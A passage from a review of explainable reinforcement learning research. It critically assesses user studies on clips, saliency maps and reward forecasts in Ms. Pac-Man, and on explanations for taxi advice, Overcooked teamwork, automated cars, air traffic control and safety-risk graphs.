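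To find a clip, the program searches a record of the agent's past play. It first reduces each stored screen to a short list of numbers, $E(o_i)$, and does the same for the current screen $\hat o$. It then finds the stored screen whose numbers are closest:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert E(o_i)-E(\hat o)\rVert$$

The clip shows what the agent did from that moment on. In this study, the numbers came from the agent's own hidden layers, so "similar" means that the agent's network responds to the two screens in similar ways, even though a person might not think they look alike. The clip is only indirect evidence about the present decision, because a ghost in a slightly different place could lead the agent to do something else.

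The table gives the number of correct answers out of about 100 for each goal, followed by the overall accuracy.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar situation | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0 |
| Reward forecast | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9 |
| Next action in words | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7 |
| SARFA map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5 |

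Only the clips let people do better than guessing for every goal. With clips, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with five to nine people for each of the other explanations. About five would have done so by guessing.

### Which goals people confused

Even with clips, people often confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 46 answers were "pills and ghosts" and only 41 were correct. An agent on its way to an energy pill also eats the dots in its path, so a few seconds of play can fit both goals.

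The agent whose goal was to lose a life normally runs towards ghosts, but it has to avoid them while they are blue, because touching a blue ghost would eat the ghost instead of ending the game. In a clip from one of those periods, it would seem to be trying to survive. The agents also made mistakes, and one participant quoted in Towers's thesis couldn't tell whether an agent had meant to be eaten or had just played badly.

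The reward forecast helped people most when the goal was "lose a life", the only goal with negative rewards. People gave about 40 more correct answers with the forecast than they would have by guessing, and about 26 of these were for that goal. The other 14 or so seem to have come from people ruling out "lose a life" when the agent had a different goal. For the other three goals, they chose it in only 24 of 299 answers. Of the remaining 275 answers, 89 (32%) were correct, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing among three goals. So people apparently used only the sign of the rewards in the forecast, and about half of them missed it when it was negative.

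The forecast contained much more information than this. Someone who knew the reward rules could probably have distinguished a reward every two or three steps from one every 20 or 30. But participants found the charts difficult, and Towers and colleagues think many didn't know how to connect the size and frequency of rewards with a goal. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also describes numerical rewards as overwhelming when a policy is complex and explores demonstrations as an alternative.

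The sentence about the next action helped people recognize "survive" much less than the 46 correct answers suggest, because people chose "survive" too often. They chose it 144 times in all, though it was right only about 100 times, and they still chose it a third of the time when the agent had another goal. The sentence also sometimes predicted a move that a wall blocked, which confused several participants.

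With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often mistook "eat dots" for "pills and ghosts", "pills and ghosts" for "survive", "survive" for "pills and ghosts", and "lose a life" for "eat dots". Towers and colleagues suggest that the maps consistently misled people because the features that matter for a goal differ between people and neural networks.

That may be true, but these results are only weak evidence for it. If everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about 32% of the time ($0.75^4$). The one striking error was for "lose a life", where 37 people chose "eat dots" and only 16 were correct. Some of those errors may have occurred because people were reluctant to believe that an agent wants to die, since they rarely chose "lose a life" for any map. The study shows much more clearly that the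 maps gave people no useful information about the goals.

### Confident but wrong

Participants rated their confidence after each answer. After four questions with the same kind of explanation, they also rated from 1 to 5 how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident".

| Explanation | Confident answers (%) | Confident answers that were correct (%) | Mean rating of understanding |
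|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar situation | 68 | 57 | 3.56 |
| Next action in words | 55 | 28 | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 47 | 24 | 3.23 |
| Reward forecast | 45 | 37 | 3.01 |

People were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 62% of those confident answers were wrong. Confidence was somewhat informative for the clips, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. For the next action in words, only 21% of "very confident" answers were correct, slightly worse than guessing.

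Ranking the explanations by how well people said they understood them would have put them in the wrong order. People rated a sentence about the next action almost as highly as a clip, although they were nearly twice as accurate with clips. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it had the second-highest accuracy. Individual ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. The 32 people who said they understood little or nothing from the forecast were right 42% of the time, compared with 32% for the 40 who said they mostly or completely understood it, though that gap could be chance.

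Towers and colleagues found that participants overestimated their ability to identify goals. They conclude that the explanations caused this, but the study doesn't show that, because nobody rated their confidence without an explanation. Participants may have been just as confident after seeing only the screen. They also never learned whether their answers were right, so they couldn't correct their confidence. Their accuracy was about the same on the last question as on the first.

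The time people took predicted their accuracy better than their confidence did, with correlations of 0.325 for total time and 0.159 for average confidence. Almost everyone who spent more than eight minutes on the questions scored above 35%. Some of the others may have clicked through without reading, and the survey had no attention checks to identify them. If a quarter of the participants had answered at random, the overall accuracy of 53% with clips would mean that the rest were right about 62% of the time. Knowledge of AI made little difference. The 39 people with AI experience averaged 33%, and the other 61 averaged 36%.

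### Does showing the future work better than showing attention?

The clips and the reward forecast, which concern the agent's future, came first and second, while the SARFA map and the sentence about the next action, which concern only the present decision, came last. Despite this ranking, the detailed results don't support the broad claim that people learn more about an agent's goal from its future than from what it attends to.

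The forecast's advantage disappears when the goal "lose a life" is excluded. For the other three goals, people gave 89 correct answers out of about 300 with the 40-step forecast, and the same number with the sentence about the next action. With the SARFA maps they gave 75, exactly what guessing would give, so the maps may have been slightly worse than either.

The clips were much better than everything else, but they differed from the maps in several ways. They moved, showed a long series of real actions, and showed how the ghosts responded. One participant complained that the heat map was hard to interpret "without movement or the wider context". The clips may have worked because they showed the future, because they were videos, or because they showed the agent playing.

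Other comparisons could separate these possibilities. Researchers could lay SARFA maps over the same clips, describe each clip's events in a sentence, or show the few seconds before the decision instead of a similar situation and what followed. If people named the goal equally well from those earlier seconds, looking ahead would not explain their success. A plain recording of the agent would also be a useful baseline. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a similar one, comparing explanations of what a robot has misunderstood with watching the robot.

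A study that used video throughout provides some evidence that video alone is not enough. Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to clips of Ms. Pac-Man and found that the choice of clips mattered more than the maps.

*GANterfactual-RL* produces still images that show what would have to be different now for the agent to choose another action. The images show nothing of the future, yet they helped people understand agents' strategies in a test where they had to say which sources of reward mattered most. An explanation of the present input can therefore reveal something about goals if it shows how the input affects the choice, instead of only marking the important pixels.

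Presentation also affects how much people like an explanation. In an earlier survey by Towers, 26 students rated clips and saliency maps for three Atari games and preferred the clips in 83% of direct comparisons. The average rating for clips showing an example of the skill the agent was using rose from 3.3 to 4.0 when a short description of the skill accompanied them. The students rated their own ability to predict the agent's next action, but nobody tested it.

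Asking people to name an agent's goal also favours explanations that look ahead. A goal in this study is a rule for earning rewards, and both a reward forecast and a clip can show the agent earning them. The SARFA map instead shows which parts of the screen affected one choice. Maps would be better for other questions. For example, saliency maps exposed the agents that relied on hint pixels, and clips probably would not have.

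The results suggest that ordinary people can often recognise an agent's goal from a few seconds of relevant behaviour, but rarely from a still attention map or a chart of expected rewards.

### Predicting an agent without understanding it

A person can correctly name an agent's goal or predict its action for the wrong reason. *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) evaluated descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents, using computational tests and human participants. The computational tests revealed problems with the faithfulness of the causal explanations. How useful people found each kind of explanation depended on whether they were predicting the agent's behaviour or understanding it.

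The problem with faithfulness is unsurprising, because a causal explanation can give a good reason for an action that isn't the agent's own, as with the StarCraft II explanations. The finding about usefulness is harder to interpret because it is based on people's opinions of the explanations, which were a poor guide to performance in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models, proposes that people who have seen a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This is a reasonable requirement, but meeting it doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent has memorised a safe route through the maze, but viewers are told that it is avoiding the ghosts. They will predict its moves correctly while the ghosts behave as usual, but will be wrong once a researcher moves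 a ghost onto the route.

A prediction test is therefore more informative when it includes situations where the true reason and the plausible one lead to different actions. The language-model test does this to some extent by asking observers to predict the answer to an altered version of the question. Most tests with reinforcement learning agents have used ordinary play.

Goal naming has a similar weakness. Towers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the reward the agent received in training, but an agent may not have learned to pursue that reward in general. An agent trained to eat dots might have learned a fixed route that it follows even after the dots are gone. A viewer who noticed this would understand the agent better than one who chose "eat dots", but couldn't report it by choosing from the list of goals.

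## Do these explanations help people who supervise or work with an agent?

A person can know what an agent is trying to do, such as shorten queues at a traffic light, and still not know when to overrule it. Gozlan and Goldman designed SPOT's TRUST and INTERVENE labels to help with this decision, but they haven't yet tested the labels with operators.

### Accepting good advice and overriding bad advice

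Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance alone, which is how often someone takes the advice. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance.

An explanation can improve people's results without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose a supervisor makes 100 choices between two options, and the agent's advice is right 80 times. If the supervisor accepts 70% of both the good and the bad advice, they get 56 choices right by accepting good advice and six by rejecting bad advice, for a total of 62. If an explanation makes them accept 90% of both, the total rises to 72 + 2 = 74, but they now accept 18 of the 20 bad suggestions instead of 14.

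Many researchers therefore ask people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. This lets them calculate two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice wrong}}$$

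Both rates leave out cases where the person already agreed with the advice, because these don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on various AI systems, 20 of which used participants without relevant expertise. They list explanations that mark important features, such as saliency maps, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly concludes that such explanations rarely help. Methods that make people think harder about the decision had better results.

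A November 2026 study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a pattern much like the one in the example. Adding explanations in words raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). The rate at which people overrode wrong advice did not change significantly (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). The explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow the advice, but the study found no evidence that they helped people tell when it was wrong.

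None of this evidence is specific to reinforcement learning, where good advice is also harder to define. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent makes all the later decisions, but a person who receives advice may make some of them instead. For example, an agent might advise a taxi driver to enter a quiet district because it plans to go on to a busy one. A driver who follows only the first piece of advice will be left in the quiet district, where there are few passengers.

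### Advice for a taxi driver

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents an adviser for this kind of task. One network uses data from New York to predict how many people will want a taxi in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, and a reinforcement learning agent uses the prediction to recommend a move to the driver. The driver earns 10 points for each passenger dropped off and loses 1 for each step without a passenger.

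The explanation covers both the agent's input and its plans. It lists the features that contributed most to the predicted demand at a chosen location. A heat map shows where predicted demand is high compared with the number of available taxis. Arrows over the map show the move the agent recommends from each cell, and letters mark the next few stops on its route. The arrows are darker where the gap between the best and worst Q-values is larger, the same measure of importance that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

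The researchers compared this display with five saliency maps made with LIME. Each of the 28 participants played 12 steps with each kind of explanation, and half started with the ADESSE display. People took about 27% less time to choose a move with the ADESSE display (p = 0.007) and rated it higher on all seven questions about satisfaction. They also earned more points with it on average (98.2 compared with 90.2), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the researchers present it as a finding in the paper's abstract.

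The time saved may be due more to how long it takes to read five saliency maps than to ADESSE itself. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either display was better than none. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often people followed the advice but did not report the results. Those results would have measured appropriate reliance only if the researchers had also worked out which advice was good.

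### Cooking with an agent

People who work with an agent must coordinate with it as well as judge its choices. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested whether knowing the agent's next task helps. They used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by serving soup.

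One part of their agent, the manager, chooses among 12 tasks, such as putting an onion in a pot. Another part chooses the movements to carry out the task. The explanations put the manager's choice into words, such as "I want to put onion in pot". This requires no separate model of the agent, because the agent's movements depend on that choice.

In a pilot test, announcing every choice overwhelmed people. The final system therefore gave explanations mainly when the person was in the agent's way, when the task was essential for finishing a soup, when the agent had travelled a certain distance or when it changed tasks. It waited at least six seconds between messages.

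The experiment had 38 participants from the researchers' academic community, most of them experienced with video games. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 read them as text, and 10 heard them spoken. Each person played four 80-second rounds.

| | No explanations | Text or speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 125.0 | 114.2 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 9.3 |

Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.136 for the score and 0.087 for the improvement). With so few people, the study could reliably detect only large effects. But based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the score runs from about 25 points worse to 4 points better, so a large benefit for players like these is unlikely.

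Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster. But the people with explanations may have improved faster because they started further behind. If the mean scores are averages over the four rounds, the fitted lines rise from about 100 to 128 points with explanations and from about 118 to 132 without them, so the group with explanations was still behind in the last round. That group may have started lower because the messages distracted people, or by chance.

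Spoken explanations also seemed to damage people's bond with the agent, which they rated on average at 3.2 out of 7 with speech, 4.3 with text and 4.7 with no explanations (p = 0.003). But in an earlier, shorter report on the same experiment, Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant effect on any of these ratings, so the result needs to be repeated. The quality of the computer voice also varied between participants' browsers.

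Their proposed reason for the rating is that the manager chooses again at every time step and can drop a task it has just announced. One participant noticed that the agent would often announce one task and then carry out a different one. The message accurately reported the agent's choice at that moment, but people took it as a commitment and planned around it. An explanation meant for a teammate needs to predict what the agent will do over the next few seconds, and this agent had no plan that far ahead.

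People also have to notice the explanation. Several participants who were given text explanations overlooked them until late in the experiment because they were watching the middle of the screen. Experienced players may not have needed them. Fernandes and Sardinha cite an earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues, in which simple status messages helped beginners but explanations made experts perform worse.

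### Passengers in automated cars

In *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a much larger group of 800 people, who experienced simulated automated drives in an online study. The researchers' system generates notices from the reasoning of a planner, a program that works out a car's manoeuvres under uncertainty. People who received the notices reported less misunderstanding than those who saw only an ordinary moving display.

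The other benefits depended on the participant. Reported understanding rose among people who had used driver-assistance features, and among people who hadn't used them but didn't distrust them. Trust rose only in a narrower group, which included people over 60 who had used such features and didn't distrust them. The result for trust is less certain, because some differences will appear by chance when researchers look at many subgroups.

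These outcomes measure how people feel about the car, not how they decide when to take over from it. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants' ratings of their own understanding poorly predicted their accuracy.

*What and When to Explain?* has a similar limitation, although it tested displays in real cars on the road. Passengers saw what the car had perceived, what it was attending to, or both. Showing what the car had perceived improved passengers' sense of safety, trust and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental effort, even though the display did not explain why the car acted as it did. Such a display may reassure a passenger, but a safety driver would also need to know when the car was about to make a mistake.

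### A flight around a no-fly zone

Air traffic controllers would have to make that kind of judgement about advice from an agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) took a first step by training a DQN agent to steer one simulated aircraft. The aircraft flies from the top centre to the bottom centre of a square 40 nautical miles wide. A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles blocks the direct route. At each step, the agent turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keeps it on its current heading.

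The agent receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. To explain a decision, the researchers calculate how sensitive the highest Q-value is to each number and show the results as a bar chart. They describe the bars for one successful flight:

| Steps | What the bars showed | The researchers' interpretation |
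|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | The zone mattered a lot, and the distance from the target mattered increasingly | The agent balances safety against progress |
| 150–200 | The zone's coordinates had their highest bars | The agent concentrates on avoiding the zone |
| 200–315 | The distance from the target dominated, and the aircraft's sideways position mattered more | The agent lines up with the target |

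This explanation is plausible, but the bars are weak evidence for it. The bars for the zone's coordinates show how the Q-value would change if the zone moved, but the paper's description suggests that the zone stayed in the same place throughout training. If so, the agent never had to learn how to respond to a different position. Moving the zone and checking whether the aircraft still avoids it would be a much better test.

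The bar for distance has a related problem. With the target at the point (20, 0), the distance follows directly from the aircraft's coordinates $x$ and $y$:

$$\delta = \sqrt{(x-20)^2 + y^2}$$

The gradient measures the effect of changing the distance while the aircraft stays where it is, which cannot happen. The network can also get the same information from the coordinates, so the target's importance may be split arbitrarily among several bars. Because the bars explain only the highest Q-value, they may not show what makes the agent turn left instead of right.

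Reward decomposition could answer that last question more directly. The agent loses 200 points for entering the zone, 50 for touching the edge of the grid and 2 for each step that takes it further from the target. It earns 200 points for reaching the target exactly, but only 150 for leaving the grid 5 miles to one side. If the agent learned separate Q-values for these rewards, a controller could see whether the agent was turning to avoid the zone or to finish closer to the target. The paper's conclusion lists reward decomposition among the methods used, but the introduction calls it a planned addition. The paper lists the rewards but shows no Q-values split by type.

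Mehmeti and colleagues claim that their display builds trust, but they report no test with controllers. By contrast, the MAHALO project, described in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, ended with trials involving 35 working controllers in two EU countries. Its system combined deep learning and reinforcement learning to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and it displayed reasons for its solutions. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, the trials examined the effects of transparency, traffic complexity and how closely the system conformed to controllers' own ways of working. They measured workload, performance, understanding, trust and acceptance.

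### Showing the risk of an action

A tall bar for the no-fly zone doesn't show whether the aircraft is about to enter it. In *xSRL* (2025), Shefin, Rahman and colleagues object more generally that saliency maps are inadequate for safety-critical agents, because the maps explain each decision separately while danger can build up over a series of actions. Such agents also have to balance their task against safety limits, and a saliency map doesn't show how they do it. Ordinary reward decomposition can miss this balance too, because some agents learn about safety through a separate objective or policy instead of through the reward.

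Their method, xSRL, trains two networks to predict the consequences of a finished agent's actions. One estimates the return from the task. The other estimates the future cost of breaking safety rules:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k\, c_{t+k} \,\middle|\, S_t=s, A_t=a\right]$$

Here $c_{t+k}$ is the safety cost at step $t+k$, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor for risk. Breaking a rule ends the episode, so if each violation has a cost of 1, the result is the probability of a violation, with later violations counting for less. The method then groups similar states and draws a graph of how the agent moves between the groups. The graph shows the average task value and risk for each group. If the agent has a separate safety policy, the graph also shows whether the agent chose each action for the task or for safety.

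The graph greatly simplifies the agent. In a navigation task, it correctly predicted 63% of an ordinary agent's actions, but only 43% when an attacker forced some of the actions, and between 32% and 34% for agents with added protection. It was therefore least accurate in some of the situations where a supervisor would need it most. The introduction gives the error in the risk estimates as less than 33.5%, but the paper's table shows errors from 33% to 63%.

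Shefin and colleagues tested the explanations on 270 students and online participants. Each person saw the two values for individual states, a graph without those values, or the full xSRL graph. They answered questions about what an agent would do in a risky state, why it would do it, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents (%) | Correct, protected agents (%) |
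|---|---|---|
| Task value and risk only | 48.1 | 68.9 |
| Graph only | 60.4 | 73.7 |
| Full xSRL graph | 60.4 | 77.4 |

The researchers conclude that the combination works best, but for unprotected agents it did no better than the graph alone. For protected agents, it led by less than 4 points, which could easily be chance with about 90 people per explanation. The figures for the graph alone also contain an error, because the paper's separate results for the three protected agents are 80%, 40.2% and 73.3%, which average 64.5%, not 73.7%. If the lower average is correct, the risk estimates helped much more than the table shows.

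No group saw saliency maps, so the study doesn't test the criticism that led to the method. It did ask participants to choose the safer of two agents, which is close to a decision a real supervisor would make. Averaged over the three kinds of protection, 70% chose correctly with the two values, 84% with the graph and 81% with xSRL. But participants had already watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, so many could have answered without using the explanations.
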